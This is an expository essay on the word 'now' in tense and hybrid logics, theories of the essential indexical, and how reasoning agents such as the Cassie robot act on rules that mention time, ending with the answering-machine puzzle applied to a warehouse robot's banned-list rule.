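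Now closed has the same truth value wherever it occurs, so we can settle it in advance. Either the door is closed when the supervisor speaks, and the prediction amounts to X closed, or it is open, and the prediction amounts to X ¬closed. This gives

(closed ∧ X closed) ∨ (¬closed ∧ X ¬closed),

which doesn't contain Now. In general, if φ contains Now ψ, it is equivalent to

(Now ψ ∧ φ⊤) ∨ (¬Now ψ ∧ φ⊥),

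where φ⊤ has a true sentence in place of Now ψ and φ⊥ has a false one. (The version printed in the paper lacks ¬Now ψ, presumably through a misprint.) One repeats this step until no Now lies inside another operator. Each remaining Now ψ can then shrink to ψ, because they agree at the time of speaking. The result may be much longer than the original, since every step writes the formula out twice.

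The method fails on F ∀x (Now Inside x → Outside x) because x stands for a different person each time, so Now Inside x has no single truth value to settle in advance. If Ann, Ben and Cal were the only people, the warden could list all eight combinations of who is inside. But "everyone" can cover any number of people, so no finite list can include every combination.

The warden might instead carry people forward two at a time:

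∀x ∀y (Inside x ∧ Inside y → F (Outside x ∧ Outside y)).

This is right for two occupants but not for three. If three occupants take turns being the only one inside, any two of them are outside together at some time, but all three never are. Adding a third variable would handle three occupants but fail with four, because a formula of fixed length can track only a limited number of people from one time to another. This example illustrates the obstacle without proving that every possible formula fails, but Kamp and Frank Vlach both held that "now" cannot be eliminated once tense logic has quantifiers.

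Critics of tense logic have used the result as an argument for quantifying over times explicitly. *‘Now’ and ‘Then’ in Tense Logic* replies that "now" is eliminable even there if the logic has enough quantificational structure. It is easy to see how extra quantifiers could help. A warden with a clipboard writes down the names of everyone inside and later checks that all the people on the list are outside. With a quantifier over lists, this becomes

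∃L (∀x (x is on L ↔ Inside x) ∧ F ∀x (x is on L → Outside x)),

provided that nobody can alter the list. No time variable appears in this formula, but L preserves a fact about the time of speaking until the time of evaluation. The critics could fairly answer that the warden still has to store something, and that a time is simpler to store than a list.

### Naming and storing times

Hybrid logic lets operators refer to particular times by adding nominals, which are formulas true at exactly one time. If i is a nominal, @ᵢφ means that φ is true at the time that i names, regardless of the current time of evaluation. A nominal for 09:01 refers to that time just as the dated constant does in Closed(door, 09:01). According to 孙 and 郭, Prior used such a logic to connect Kamp's two-time semantics with ordinary tense logic.

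Blackburn and Jørgensen add a special nominal, now. Their models contain a set of contexts and a function η that gives the time of utterance in each context. In Kaplan's terms, η is the character of "now". The nominal now is true in context c only at the time η(c), and @now functions as Kamp's operator. They call a formula logically valid if it is true at every time in every context, and contextually valid if it is true whenever someone utters it. The formula now, by itself, is contextually but not logically valid.

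Blackburn and Jørgensen treat yesterday, today and tomorrow as stretches of time around the time of utterance, η(c). They place ten conditions on these three days. For example, η(c) lies within today, and all of yesterday comes before all of today, with no gap between them. The conditions apply only to the three days, so time as a whole may still be linear, branching or dense.

One use of this logic is to detect incoherent sentences such as "Niels will die yesterday", which becomes

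F (yesterday ∧ Niels-die).

No one can utter this formula truly, because some time after now would have to belong to yesterday, and yesterday ended before today began. An order to close the door "yesterday" fails for the same reason. This argument depends on evaluating the formula at the time of utterance. If we keep the context but evaluate the formula at a time three days earlier, yesterday still lies ahead, and the formula may well be true.

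Adding *now* to a hybrid logic doesn't make it computationally harder to decide whether a formula can be true, because a program can replace *now* with an ordinary nominal that the formula doesn't already contain. Adding *yesterday*, *today* and *tomorrow* doesn't make it harder either if time is linear, but Blackburn and Jørgensen leave the general case open.

A single fixed "now" is not always what an author needs. Suppose the warden turns the evacuation order into a standing rule for whenever the alarm rings:

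G (alarm → F ∀x (Now Inside x → Outside x)).

If the warden issues the rule in January and the alarm rings in June, Now still refers to January. The formula therefore requires the people who were inside in January to be outside, rather than the people who are inside in June. In English the warden would probably use "then" rather than "now". The formal language needs a way to store the time of the alarm when it rings.

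Some hybrid logics have an operator for this, the downarrow, which Weber (2007), in *Hybrid Branching-Time Logics*, describes as binding a variable to the current state. ↓i φ stores the present time of evaluation under the name i and then evaluates φ, and @ᵢ returns to the stored time. Adding this operator to a language with quantifiers over people gives the rule

G (alarm → ↓i F ∀x (@ᵢ Inside x → Outside x)).

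Here ↓i comes after alarm, so it stores the time of each alarm. If it came at the front of the formula, it would store the time of issue instead, and the rule would again concern the people inside in January. The position of ↓i therefore determines whether "now" is fixed or moving.

This convenience makes automated reasoning harder. Weber reports that with the downarrow no program can decide, for arbitrary structures, whether a formula can be true. For linear structures such as traces, a program can decide it, but the time needed is non-elementary, meaning it grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. This is already the case with two stored times. With one stored time, the problem needs only exponential memory, and the language can still express everything first-order logic can express about a trace. These results are for propositional languages, without quantifiers over people.

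### "From now on"

Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (1995), in *A hierarchy of temporal logics with past*, proposed a different operator, N, for "from now on". It makes the present the first instant of the trace and discards everything earlier. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen introduce it with an alarm that should ring only if there has been a problem. With P now including the present, the requirement is

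G (alarm → P problem).

Suppose the alarm also has a reset button, and the requirement should apply afresh after each reset. The obvious attempt is

G (reset → G (alarm → P problem)).

Consider a trace with a problem at minute 0, a reset at minute 1 and an alarm at minute 2. The formula is true, because P still reaches back to minute 0, so the old problem excuses the new alarm. With N the requirement becomes

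G (reset → N G (alarm → P problem)).

At minute 1, N removes minute 0 from the trace. The remaining trace contains an alarm but no problem, so the formula is false, as it should be.

Laroussinie and colleagues note in a footnote that N has no connection with Kamp's operator. Kamp's Now returns to the time of speaking, whereas N stays at the time of evaluation. F Now closed is true if the door is closed at the time of speaking, but F N closed is true if the door is closed at some time from then on. N makes no difference to a formula without past operators. For example, "from now on, always keep the door closed" is N G closed, which is equivalent to G closed. N matters for an order such as "from now on, open the door only if someone has asked", because it excludes earlier requests.

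Any formula with N has an equivalent in plain LTL that is true at the first state of the same traces, but the equivalent can be much longer. Suppose a warehouse has n sensors, and a specification requires the door to be in its original position whenever all the sensors show their original readings. Past operators can refer to the original state because it is the only one with no state before it. With them, the specification's length grows in proportion to n. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that its shortest equivalent without past operators grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ. Putting GN in front of the specification applies it from every state, treating that state as the original one. The door must then be in the same position at any two times when the sensors show the same readings. Even with past operators, any formula that expresses this without N has a length that grows at least as fast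 as 2ⁿ, which is about a million for 20 sensors.

The shorter formulas don't make verification easier. Checking that every possible run of a system satisfies an LTL formula takes memory polynomial in the size of the problem, with or without past operators. With N, the memory needed can be exponential, even if the formula has only one N inside one G. Laroussinie and colleagues write that this came as a surprise. Checking a single trace is much easier. If the trace eventually repeats itself, as the door's does once the door stays closed, the time needed grows with the square of the formula's length and linearly with the length of the trace up to the end of its first repetition.

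N can also express the evacuation order. Let first be true only at the first instant of a trace. Then

N F ∀x (P (first ∧ Inside x) → Outside x)

makes the present the first instant, moves to a later time, and uses P to look back at who was inside. This doesn't conflict with Kamp's result, because N has already cut off the rest of the past. But the cut is permanent for everything inside N. If the order concerned "everyone who has signed in before now", N would delete the very sign-ins that the warden wants to check. The downarrow keeps them, since ↓i F ∀x (@ᵢ P SignedIn x → Outside x) returns to the stored time and looks back from there. Weber accordingly warns against thinking of N as a kind of variable for a state, because a variable allows one to name a state and then talk about its past.

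## How does an agent act at the right moment on a rule that mentions time?

An agent can know what it should do at noon and still do nothing when noon comes. *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) gives the example of a professor who wants to attend a department meeting on time and correctly believes that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he suddenly gets up and goes.

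The professor moved because he came to believe that the meeting starts now. He had believed all along that it starts at noon, so that belief can't explain why he moved when he did. Perry calls "now" an essential indexical because replacing it with another name for the same time destroys the explanation, or at least requires an extra assumption. "He left because he believed that the meeting starts at noon" seems to explain his leaving only because we assume he knew it was noon. If he had thought it was 5 p.m., his belief about noon would not explain why he left.

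Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is "locating beliefs". He imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook and could mark the same eternal sentences in it as true, but who disagree about where they are. Likewise, two warehouse robots could store the same timetable, yet one could close the door at 09:00 and the other at 10:00 because its clock is an hour slow.

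Perry argues that a description such as "the moment when the bell strikes twelve" cannot replace "now" in a person's belief. A person who thinks "it is now time to rake the leaves" may have no description that fits only that moment, and a person who has one must still believe that the moment it describes is now. In Kaplan's terms, "the meeting starts at noon" and "the meeting starts now", spoken at noon, have the same content but different characters. Perry concludes that we must distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. The professor's belief state changed at noon, even if he learned no new fact about the meeting.

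### Can an agent act without "I"?

Perry also gives an example with "I". He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and stopped only when he realised "I am making a mess". Most of the later debate has been about "I", on the assumption that "now" works the same way.

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that an agent must think in terms of "I" to act. Suppose François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks under the table. Cappelen and Dever consider these beliefs and this desire a complete explanation of why he ducks. Perry's followers would add that he must also believe "I am François".

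The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* reports an objection from Dilip Ninan and Stephan Torre that a bystander, Anais, could have all the beliefs and desires about François that he has himself, yet run for help instead of ducking. Cappelen and Dever's model explains the difference by giving every agent an inventory of possible actions. An intention leads to action only if it matches something in the agent's inventory. François's ducking is in his inventory but not in Anais's, so the same intention produces no action in her.

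Cappelen and Dever describe a robot, Robbie, that uses cameras and GPS to build a map with coordinates centred on the Earth. The map includes Robbie, labelled "R" and represented like any other object. To put a book on a table, Robbie's program finds the book nearest R and moves R's parts until they reach it. Robbie can put the book on the table without representing which object on the map is itself. An action may depend on a relation between the agent and its target, but Cappelen and Dever call it a fallacy to infer that the agent must represent that relation. To catch a fly ball, a baseball player has to keep a certain rate of change constant while running, but he needs no beliefs about rates of change.

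Magidor is also a sceptic, but she mainly argues against the claim that such attitudes require a new theory of belief and desire. Stokke calls this claim Exceptionalism, to distinguish it from Essentialism, the claim that intentional action requires such attitudes. Someone could accept that the professor had to think "now" to move and still deny that his thought requires a new theory of belief.

### Why "now" is harder to do without

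In *Temporal indexicals are essential*, Morgan argues that agents can't act without "now", though he leaves open whether they can act without "I". In his view, an explanation of an action is incomplete if someone could have every belief and desire it lists and still not act. Every explanation without "now" is incomplete by this standard, because an agent with all the attitudes it lists could still believe that now is not the time they concern, and would then not act.

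José Luis Bermúdez had given the same argument for "I". Sceptics can resist his version with an idea from Ruth Millikan's *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). On her view, each person has a private inner name for herself that leads directly to action. When Millikan has a desire to run that contains her inner name, her legs start to move. The name refers to Millikan every time she uses it, so it is an ordinary name and not an indexical.

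Morgan shows that this doesn't work for "now". If one inner word stood for the present, it would have to refer to 3 p.m. at 3 p.m. and to 8 p.m. at 8 p.m., which would make it an indexical. If every moment had its own inner word, each word would occur only once, so the agent couldn't have a stable disposition to act on it, and we couldn't explain how the word came to refer to its moment.

Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, adds an argument about what an explanation of an action must cover. In a case he takes from Magidor, she intends that Oxfam receive a donation and reaches into her pocket for a banknote, without forming any intention about herself. She is the one who donates because the intention is hers, and one person's intention can't be carried out in someone else's action. Now suppose that Morgan does his physiotherapy exercises at 12:03. If he merely intended to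 do them at some time, he could have acted on that intention at any later moment, so having it at 12:03 doesn't explain why he did them then. An intention to do them "at 12:03" explains the timing only if he knew that it was 12:03.

The sceptics designed their examples to remove "I", so the examples don't address this argument. Robbie's program always uses the latest map, and Robbie acts when that map is similar enough to a target map. The map needs no label for the present because Robbie treats whatever is on it as current.

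Sceptics could still apply their point about the baseball player to time, and say that an agent must respond to the present but need not represent it. Morgan considers someone who wants to go to a meeting at any time at all. He doubts that an unconscious mechanism could pick the moment for her, because such mechanisms learn by repetition and 3 p.m. on a particular day happens only once. But if the agent has a set time for acting, comparing that time with a clock is repeatable, and an oven timer does it without learning anything. The timer works only because its clock indicates the present time, whatever that is, so it too contains something that behaves like an indexical. Morgan also assumes that the agent's own attitudes always explain why she acts when she does. A sceptic who thinks a random event in the brain could pick the moment would reject this.

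Morgan therefore argues convincingly that an agent that acts on a schedule needs something to keep track of the present. It needs nothing comparable for "I", since it never has to work out through whom it will act. It is less clear that keeping track of the present requires a thought with "now" in it. This may be hard to settle for people, but a robot's designer has to decide where the current time is kept.

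### The fire alarm

Ismail and Shapiro faced this decision in *Two Problems with Reasoning and Acting in Time* (2000) with Cassie, an agent that takes commands and answers questions in a fragment of English. One version ran on a wheeled robot with sonar and cameras, and another was a simulated robot that cleared unexploded bombs. Cassie has to report what it has done, so it keeps beliefs about the past, each dated with an interval rather than an instant. For example, Holds(Sounds(alarm), t₀) means "the alarm was sounding at t₀".

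Cassie's software keeps the current time in a variable, NOW, rather than among these beliefs. The value of NOW is always one of the time terms t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, and it changes when Cassie acts. Ismail and Shapiro write \*NOW for the current value. If someone enters a sentence containing \*NOW at t₁, Cassie stores the sentence with t₁ in place of \*NOW. In Kaplan's terms, Cassie's memory holds contents and no characters.

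Suppose Cassie works in a factory and must leave the building when the fire alarm sounds. The obvious formula is

∀t When Holds(Sounds(alarm), t) DO Leave(building).

A universal quantifier over times works well for ordinary inference. From "whenever it rains, the road is wet" and "it rained yesterday", Cassie can conclude that the road was wet yesterday. But suppose Cassie learns the alarm rule at t₁, and at t₂ someone mentions that the alarm sounded at some earlier time, t₀. The new belief matches the rule with t = t₀, so Cassie leaves the building even though it is not on fire.

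Cassie makes this mistake because it has a memory. An agent that deleted every belief as soon as it stopped being true wouldn't react to past alarms, but it also couldn't tell anyone that an alarm had sounded.

### Repairs that fail

One might tie the action to the time of the alarm:

∀t When Holds(Sounds(alarm), t) DO Perform(Leave(building), t).

Cassie, told about the alarm at t₀, would now have to leave the building at t₀, but that time is in the past and agents can only act in the present.

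The rule should require Cassie to leave when the alarm is sounding now. But if the programmer writes \*NOW into the rule at t₁, Cassie stores "when the alarm sounds at t₁, leave". This is the fixed reading, and the rule is useless once t₁ has passed.

Another repair adds a predicate for being the current time:

∀t When (Holds(Sounds(alarm), t) ∧ NOW(t)) DO Leave(building).

NOW(t) describes a temporary state, just as Sounds(alarm) does, because the current time keeps changing. Cassie's notation requires a time for every temporary state, so NOW(t) must be written as Holds(NOW(t), t), meaning "t is the current time at t". This is true of every time, including t₀, so Cassie leaves the building again.

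One could instead give NOW(t) no time of its own and delete it when it stops being true. Ismail and Shapiro object that Cassie would then lose beliefs that were correct when it formed them. It would also misreport other people's beliefs. Suppose someone tells Cassie that John believes t₂ is the current time. If Cassie still has Believe(John, NOW(t₂)) at t₃, it would represent John as believing that it is still t₂. Cassie can update its own belief about the time, but it can't simply do the same for John.

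The last repair borrows Kamp's idea of using two times. Let Asserted(p, t) mean that Cassie came to believe p at t. The rule becomes

∀t When Asserted(Holds(Sounds(alarm), t), t) DO Leave(building).

Cassie now leaves only if it learns of the alarm while the alarm is sounding. This handles the original fire alarm case, but it fails when Cassie takes time to infer that the alarm is sounding. Suppose Cassie also knows that the alarm sounds whenever a red lamp flashes. It sees the lamp flash at t₁, does something else, and concludes at t₂ that the alarm was sounding at t₁. Because the two times differ, Cassie stays, even if the alarm is still sounding. The rule would have to mention the time when Cassie draws the conclusion, which nobody knows in advance.

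The repair also fails when Cassie searches its memory for an answer. Suppose it has a plan to cross a street if the walk light is on, written as

∀t ActIf Asserted(Holds(On(walk-light), t), t) THEN Cross(street).

To carry out the plan, Cassie looks for any time t that fits. If it saw the light on yesterday, that time fits, so Cassie crosses without checking the light today.

### Supplying the time when the rule is used

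Ismail and Shapiro's solution is to remove the time from the rule:

When Sounds(alarm) DO Leave(building).

The inference procedure supplies the time instead. Whenever Cassie acquires a belief, the procedure looks for rules that match it exactly. If the belief has the form Holds(s, \*NOW), the procedure also removes the time and looks for rules that match s alone.

Suppose that Cassie again hears at t₂ that the alarm sounded at t₀. Holds(Sounds(alarm), t₀) doesn't match the rule's condition, Sounds(alarm), because it includes a time. The procedure compares t₀ with the current time, t₂. They differ, so it stops. At t₃ the alarm sounds, and Cassie records Holds(Sounds(alarm), t₃). Because t₃ is the current time, the procedure removes the time, leaving Sounds(alarm). This matches the rule, and Cassie leaves.

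The procedure works in the opposite direction for questions. To decide whether the walk light is on, Cassie turns On(walk-light) into Holds(On(walk-light), \*NOW) and searches for that. Yesterday's observation doesn't match because it has an earlier time.

This implements the moving reading, but the rule has no word or variable for "now". Some human thoughts may be similar. Romdenh-Romluc (2021), in *Now-thoughts*, tentatively argues that someone who feels warmth on her skin and says "now the sun is shining" may just be registering the sunshine, as someone who says "it's raining" registers rain, and not thinking about a time. This would explain why she can be wrong about the sun but apparently not about whether the time is now.

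The solution distinguishes sharply between the present and all other times. If a colleague tells Cassie that the alarm was sounding a minute ago, Cassie stays where it is, just as it would for an alarm last year. A person would probably leave, because a fire can keep burning after the alarm stops. To make Cassie leave too, the programmer would need a rule about fires or recent alarms.

### The walk light

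The same example shows another problem, which Ismail and Shapiro call the problem of the fleeting now. Suppose someone tells Cassie at t₁ to cross the street if the walk light is on. To follow the instruction, Cassie must determine whether the light is on at t₁. It doesn't know, so it turns its cameras towards the light, an action that moves NOW to t₂. Cassie sees that the light is on and records this for an interval that includes t₂. But it has no observation for t₁, so it can't deduce that the light was on then, and it doesn't cross even though the light is on.

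Looking again won't help, because every look takes time. The problem would arise with other inference procedures too, whenever an agent has to do something to learn about the present.

Ismail and Shapiro's solution relies on the fact that the English word "now" can cover periods of different lengths. Someone can truly say both "I am now sitting in my office" and "I am now working on my PhD". Both uses of "now" refer to the current time, but the second covers a much longer period. The instruction to cross the street concerns a "now" long enough to include a glance at the light.

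They therefore replace the single value of NOW with a stack of intervals, each contained in the one below it. \*NOW is the interval on top. Cassie adds a shorter interval when it turns to a more detailed task and removes that interval afterwards. When time passes within a task, a new interval replaces the top one. The table shows how this works for the walk light.

| What happens | Stack, longest interval first |
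|---|---|
| Cassie asks whether the light is on at t₁ | t₁ |
| It decides to look, and adds t₂ | t₁, t₂ |
| It looks, and t₃ replaces t₂ | t₁, t₃ |
| It sees the light on and records Holds(On(walk-light), t₄), where t₄ includes t₃ | t₁, t₃ |
| It removes t₃ | t₁ |
| It assumes that t₄ also includes t₁ | t₁ |
| It concludes that the light is on at t₁, and crosses | t₁ |

Ismail and Shapiro present this as a sketch. They have no general rule for when to add or remove an interval, though they suggest adding one whenever a goal requires a subgoal and removing it once the agent achieves the subgoal.

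Ismail and Shapiro regard the assumption that t₄ includes t₁ as the most problematic step. Cassie saw the light on during t₃, which is only part of t₁, and assumes that it was on for the whole of t₁. They compare this to the frame problem, which is how to work out what stays the same when something else happens. The frame problem usually concerns whether a state continues into a later interval, whereas here the question is whether it extends over a longer interval around the observation.

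Whether the assumption is right depends on how long such states usually last. Suppose t₁ lasts ten seconds and the glance takes one. If the walk light stays on for a minute, the assumption will usually be right. If it stays on for five seconds, the assumption is always wrong, and Cassie may step into the road after the light has changed. The stack has no information about durations, so the programmer has to add it.

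### Where should the current time be kept?

Lespérance and Levesque's 1995 logic instead includes the indexicals "now" and "self" in the agent's language. Its "now" moves as time passes, as in the road-crossing plan that Ismail wrote in their notation. A programmer can see from the formula that it depends on the present, whereas in Cassie's rules that dependence is visible only in the code of the inference procedure.

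If the agent has stored "it is raining now", the sentence may be false a minute later, and so may every other stored sentence with "now" in it. As Ismail explains, Lespérance and Levesque suggest replacing "now" in all these sentences with a new constant, say c, and adding the equation c = now. "It is raining at c" can then stay in memory indefinitely, and the agent has to update only the equation as time passes.

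Ismail objects that automated reasoners normally substitute equals for equals, so from "it is raining at c" and c = now the agent could derive "it is raining now" and store it, which brings back the original problem. The designer has to block such substitutions, which takes real engineering work. Ismail also finds it odd that the agent erases a conscious belief, c = now, without any memory of having held it. This second objection matters mainly if the stored sentences are meant to model a mind, because any system that knows the time has to overwrite something as time passes.

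Another system, active logic, stores the current time as a sentence, Now(i), where i is a whole number, and replaces it with Now(i + 1) at every step of inference. Reasoning therefore takes time on the agent's own clock. Ismail objects that if one event happened at step 5 and another at step 6, nobody can later tell the agent about a third event between them, because there is no whole number between 5 and 6.

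Ismail's proposal keeps NOW out of the agent's language. The agent has a knowledge layer, where it reasons in ordinary first-order logic without indexicals, and a lower layer that controls perception and movement. NOW belongs to the lower layer because Ismail thinks that people feel time passing rather than infer it. When the agent performs a basic action at t₁, the system creates two new times, t₂ and t₃. It records that t₁ comes before t₂, that t₂ comes before t₃, and that the agent acted at t₂, and it sets NOW to t₃. Ismail proves that the agent's beliefs only increase and that NOW never moves backwards.

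Ismail also keeps a word for "I", but he argues that it isn't an indexical in a private language of thought. Only one agent uses the language, so "I" always refers to that agent and works like a name, whereas "now" changes its reference from one thought to the next. Morgan contrasts the two words in a similar way, but Ismail draws a different conclusion. He agrees with Perry that action requires indexicality, but he places it in the reasoning process rather than in the sentences the agent reasons with. Whether this refutes Morgan depends on whether a variable in the lower layer counts as part of the agent's thought, since that variable does what Morgan says "now" must do. It always refers to the current time and triggers action.

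Instructions in this system take the form Whenever(s, a), "do a whenever s holds", or When(s, a), which applies only once. A clock showing noon on a certain day is a state like any other, so Perry's professor would have the instruction When(Clock(noon), GoTo(meeting)). He leaves once he believes Holds(Clock(noon), t₇) and t₇ is the value of NOW, so he will be late if his clock is slow. He never stores the sentence "it is now noon", and remembering t₇ the next day won't send him to the meeting again, because NOW will have a different value.

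Ismail proves that when an instruction of this kind applies, the rules lead the agent to carry out the action. The proof assumes that basic actions take no time and always succeed, so it doesn't cover failures such as a jammed door. The agent must also draw every conclusion that follows from its beliefs before it acts. That is an infinite task in first-order logic, but it takes no time on the agent's clock because NOW moves only when the agent acts. Ismail notes that a designer could move NOW by a different rule, such as a regular pulse in the lower layer.

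The order in which the rules apply also affects when the agent responds. The agent consults its Whenever and When instructions only after finishing every action already on its schedule. Suppose a robot has ten minutes of work scheduled when the fire alarm starts, and the alarm sounds for one minute. The robot records the alarm and keeps working. By the time it consults the instruction to leave, the alarm is no longer sounding at \*NOW, so the robot stays in the building.

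## Which moment does "now" pick out when an instruction is carried out later?

So far, the robot has received each order at about the time someone gave it, but a written instruction can wait for months. Suppose that on 1 March a security manager writes, "Refuse entry to anyone now on the banned list." On 1 June an engineer installs the instruction in the robot that guards the warehouse door. On 1 September Ada and Ben arrive. Ada was on the list from January until April, and Ben joined it in July. Nobody else has ever been on it. Whom should the robot turn away?

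"Now" could refer to the day the instruction is written, installed or applied. In the formulas below, t ranges over all times from installation onwards.

| "Now" is the time of | Formula | Refused on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | ∀x ∀t (Arrives(x, t) ∧ Banned(x, 1 March) → Refuse(x, t)) | Ada |
| Installation | ∀x ∀t (Arrives(x, t) ∧ Banned(x, 1 June) → Refuse(x, t)) | Nobody |
| Application | ∀x ∀t (Arrives(x, t) ∧ Banned(x, t) → Refuse(x, t)) | Ben |

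The formulas differ only in the second argument of Banned. The dates 1 March and 1 June are constants, so each gives a fixed reading. The variable t gives the moving reading, because the quantifier that covers the arrivals also binds it.

Testing may not reveal which formula the robot has. If the engineer tests it on 1 June, the robot admits everyone under either the installation or the application formula, because the list is empty that day. The results differ only once Ben's name is on the list. A programmer can also choose between the formulas without noticing. Software that copies the list into memory at installation implements the installation formula, while software that reads the list at each arrival implements the application formula.

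If the manager wrote the instruction and the robot applied it within the same minute, all three formulas would give the same result. Face-to-face speech is like this, and is the case Kaplan's theory handles best.

### The answering-machine puzzle

Kaplan's theory admits only what he calls proper contexts, in which the speaker is present at the place and time of the context. "I am not here now" is false in all of them. Yet when someone phones an empty office and an answering machine plays "I am not here now", the caller learns something true. Sidelle named this puzzle in *The Answering Machine Paradox*.

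Briciu, in *Indexicals and Communicative Affordances*, traces it to three assumptions:

- The context of utterance settles what an indexical refers to.
- "I", "here" and "now" refer to the speaker, place and time of that context.
- The speaker is always at that place at that time.

Anyone who thinks the recorded message is true has to give up or amend at least one of them.

Kaplan discusses such messages in a note in *Demonstratives*, where he accepts that "now" on an answering machine refers to the time of playback. He also reports Keith Donnellan's suggestion that if sound travelled very slowly, a language might have two forms of "now", one for the time of speaking and one for the time of hearing, a distinction the manager could have used.

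For the banned list, Kaplan's basic theory makes 1 March the time of the context, so the robot should refuse Ada. If the manager is on holiday on 1 September, no proper context has her as its speaker, the warehouse door as its place and that day as its time. But if applying the instruction is like playing back a message, Kaplan's note suggests that the robot should refuse Ben. The main objection is that the note doesn't explain which recordings count as such messages. A postcard is also a record, but "now" in "It is beautiful here now" on a postcard refers to when the sender wrote it. Michaelson uses this example in *Shifty Characters* to test solutions to the puzzle.

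The banned-list instruction is harder to interpret than the phone greeting in one respect. Callers have a good reason to take the greeting as referring to the time of playback. It would be absurd if it referred to the time of recording, because nobody can be absent from the place where she is speaking. The manager's sentence contains neither "I" nor "here", and all three formulas express a possible order, so an engineer who chose the wrong one could not tell from the wording.

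Jonathan Cohen proposes a small change to Kaplan's theory. As Michaelson explains it, "I" still refers to the person who made the recording, but "here" and "now" refer to the place and time at which the machine plays it. By analogy, the robot should refuse Ben. Postcards are a difficulty for this proposal, and Cohen suggests that "now" on a postcard may be a variable that takes its value from the date or postmark on the card, rather than an indexical. Michaelson replies with the example of a friend, Tarek, who writes "It is beautiful here now" on a fine day and posts the card weeks later in terrible weather. If "now" took its value from the postmark, Tarek's sentence would be false, although it seems true.

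A file's "last modified" date is something like a postmark. Suppose the robot's software takes it as the date of "now". If the engineer saves the file again on 1 June, the robot will use the installation formula, even if the manager meant 1 March.

### Speaking at a distance

Sidelle's solution, which Briciu defends, gives up the assumption that the speaker is present. A recording device lets people speak at a distance, just as other devices let them do other things remotely. On this view, a woman who records the greeting "I am not here now" hasn't yet said it. She has only made a token, a physical copy of the sentence, and she says it each time the machine plays the greeting as she planned. Briciu compares this with a stop sign, where the traffic officer who holds up the sign is telling people to stop, but the person who made it wasn't.

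People can also use a recording to preserve what they are saying at the time, rather than to say something later. Briciu illustrates the difference with two video wills. In one, the speaker says, "Today, I met with my lawyer", and "today" is the day of recording. In the other, she tells her children, "Today, you all received a phone call from my attorney", and "today" is the day they watch the video.

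Likewise, if the manager was giving an order on 1 March and writing it down, the robot should refuse Ada. If she was instead preparing a sentence that would become an order each time someone came to the door, it should refuse Ben.

This theory also covers messages that reach someone by accident. In an example from Sidelle, the wind blows a note off an office door and someone finds it years later, miles away. Briciu holds that the note's writer says nothing to the finder, because she never planned to speak at that time and place. By the same reasoning, if another warehouse copies the manager's file without telling her, she gives no order there, and "now" in the copy doesn't refer to any time. The other warehouse's robot will still turn people away, because its software evaluates whatever formula it has.

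Roy Sorensen objects that the theory allows the dead to make assertions. In one of the video wills, the speaker says "I am dead". Sorensen argues that to assert something is to present oneself as believing it, and the dead have no beliefs. Briciu replies that an assertion made through a recording succeeds under slightly different conditions than one made face to face. Orders may escape this objection, since they don't present the speaker as believing anything in particular, but they raise a similar problem about authority. If the manager resigned in August, it is odd to claim that she gives the robot an order in September.

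Radulescu (2025), in *On Detonating*, objects more generally that the theory explains something clear by something unclear. Most readers know which time "now" refers to in a note on an office door, but they aren't sure when the author said it. Radulescu finds the same uncertainty about other actions. If someone shoots a man who dies a day later, philosophers have variously said that the killing happened at the time of the shot, over the whole period up to the death, or at no precise time. One can equally ask when the manager ordered the robot to refuse Ben, since Ben wasn't on the list in March and the manager did nothing in September.

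Radulescu therefore separates the reference of "now" from the time of speaking. Each use of "now" comes with a "detonation condition", such as someone writing the sentence or the addressee reading it, and "now" refers to the time when that condition is met. Speakers choose the condition from a short list that everyone who knows the language has learned. This is like choosing between 1 March and t in the formulas, except that readers can see the symbol in a formula but have to infer the condition behind an English "now".

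### What the writer intended

In Stefano Predelli's theory, the speaker's intention determines the context in which "now" is evaluated. People who record greetings usually intend "now" to refer to the time when the machine answers a call, while people who write postcards usually intend the time of writing, so one rule explains both cases. Under this rule, any of the three formulas for the banned list could be correct, depending on what the manager intended.

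Michaelson objects that a speaker's intention isn't enough to settle what words like "I" and "now" refer to. Suppose his office-mate is ill and her students are waiting outside. He opens the door and shouts "I am not here now", intending "I" to refer to her. The students won't understand him, and he doesn't seem to have said anything about her. Predelli would answer that what an audience understands is a poor guide to what a sentence means. But the only reason for changing Kaplan's theory was that callers understand the recorded greeting as true. If their understanding is a poor guide, Michaelson argues, the theory doesn't need to change. The manager's case raises the same difficulty, because if intentions settle the matter and she secretly meant 1 March, a robot that refuses Ben has misunderstood her, although nobody who read the instruction could have known.

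Her intention may also be less definite than the theory needs. Predelli imagines someone who leaves a note reading "I am not here now" for a person she expects home at 6 p.m. That person returns at 10 p.m. Predelli thinks "now" refers to 6 p.m., Dylan Dodd and Paula Sweeney think it refers to 10 p.m., and Briciu thinks it refers to no time. Radulescu points out that the story doesn't specify whether 6 p.m. was part of the writer's intention. The writer may have intended "now" to refer to the time of reading, and merely believed that this would be 6 p.m. In that case it refers to 10 p.m. If 6 p.m. was part of the intention, Radulescu has no clear view.

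The manager may have expected the engineer to install her instruction the same week. If so, "the people on the list this week" and "the people on the list when they arrive" both described her plan correctly when she wrote it, because she expected them to be the same people. After the delay, the two descriptions referred to different people. If she never considered a delay, she may not have intended one over the other, and if asked in September, she would be making a new decision rather than reporting an old one.

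It is also unclear whose intention counts. In *There's No Place Like "Here" and No Time Like "Now"*, Atkin (2006) describes a lecturer who writes "I am not here now" for his own door, but the next day sticks the note on a colleague's door. Students correctly take "I" to refer to the colleague. This suggests that the person who puts a note to use, who in the warehouse is the engineer, matters more than the person who wrote it. But the students still take "now" to refer to when they read the note, not when the lecturer stuck it up. So even if the engineer's intention counts, it needn't make 1 June the relevant date. Under all of these theories, "now" refers to the installation date only if somebody intended it to, although it is easy to program that reading by accident.

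Atkin also doubts that choosing a different context solves the general problem. When a hiker on television says, "The Mountain now descends steeply to the sea", "now" refers to a place. No choice of context can explain this if "now" always refers to the context's time. Predelli could exclude the example by arguing that the hiker's position, rather than the meaning of "now", shows what he is referring to. But the office door also helps to show what the note refers to, so the same argument would exclude the notes and greetings that motivated Predelli's theory.

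### What people expect of the medium

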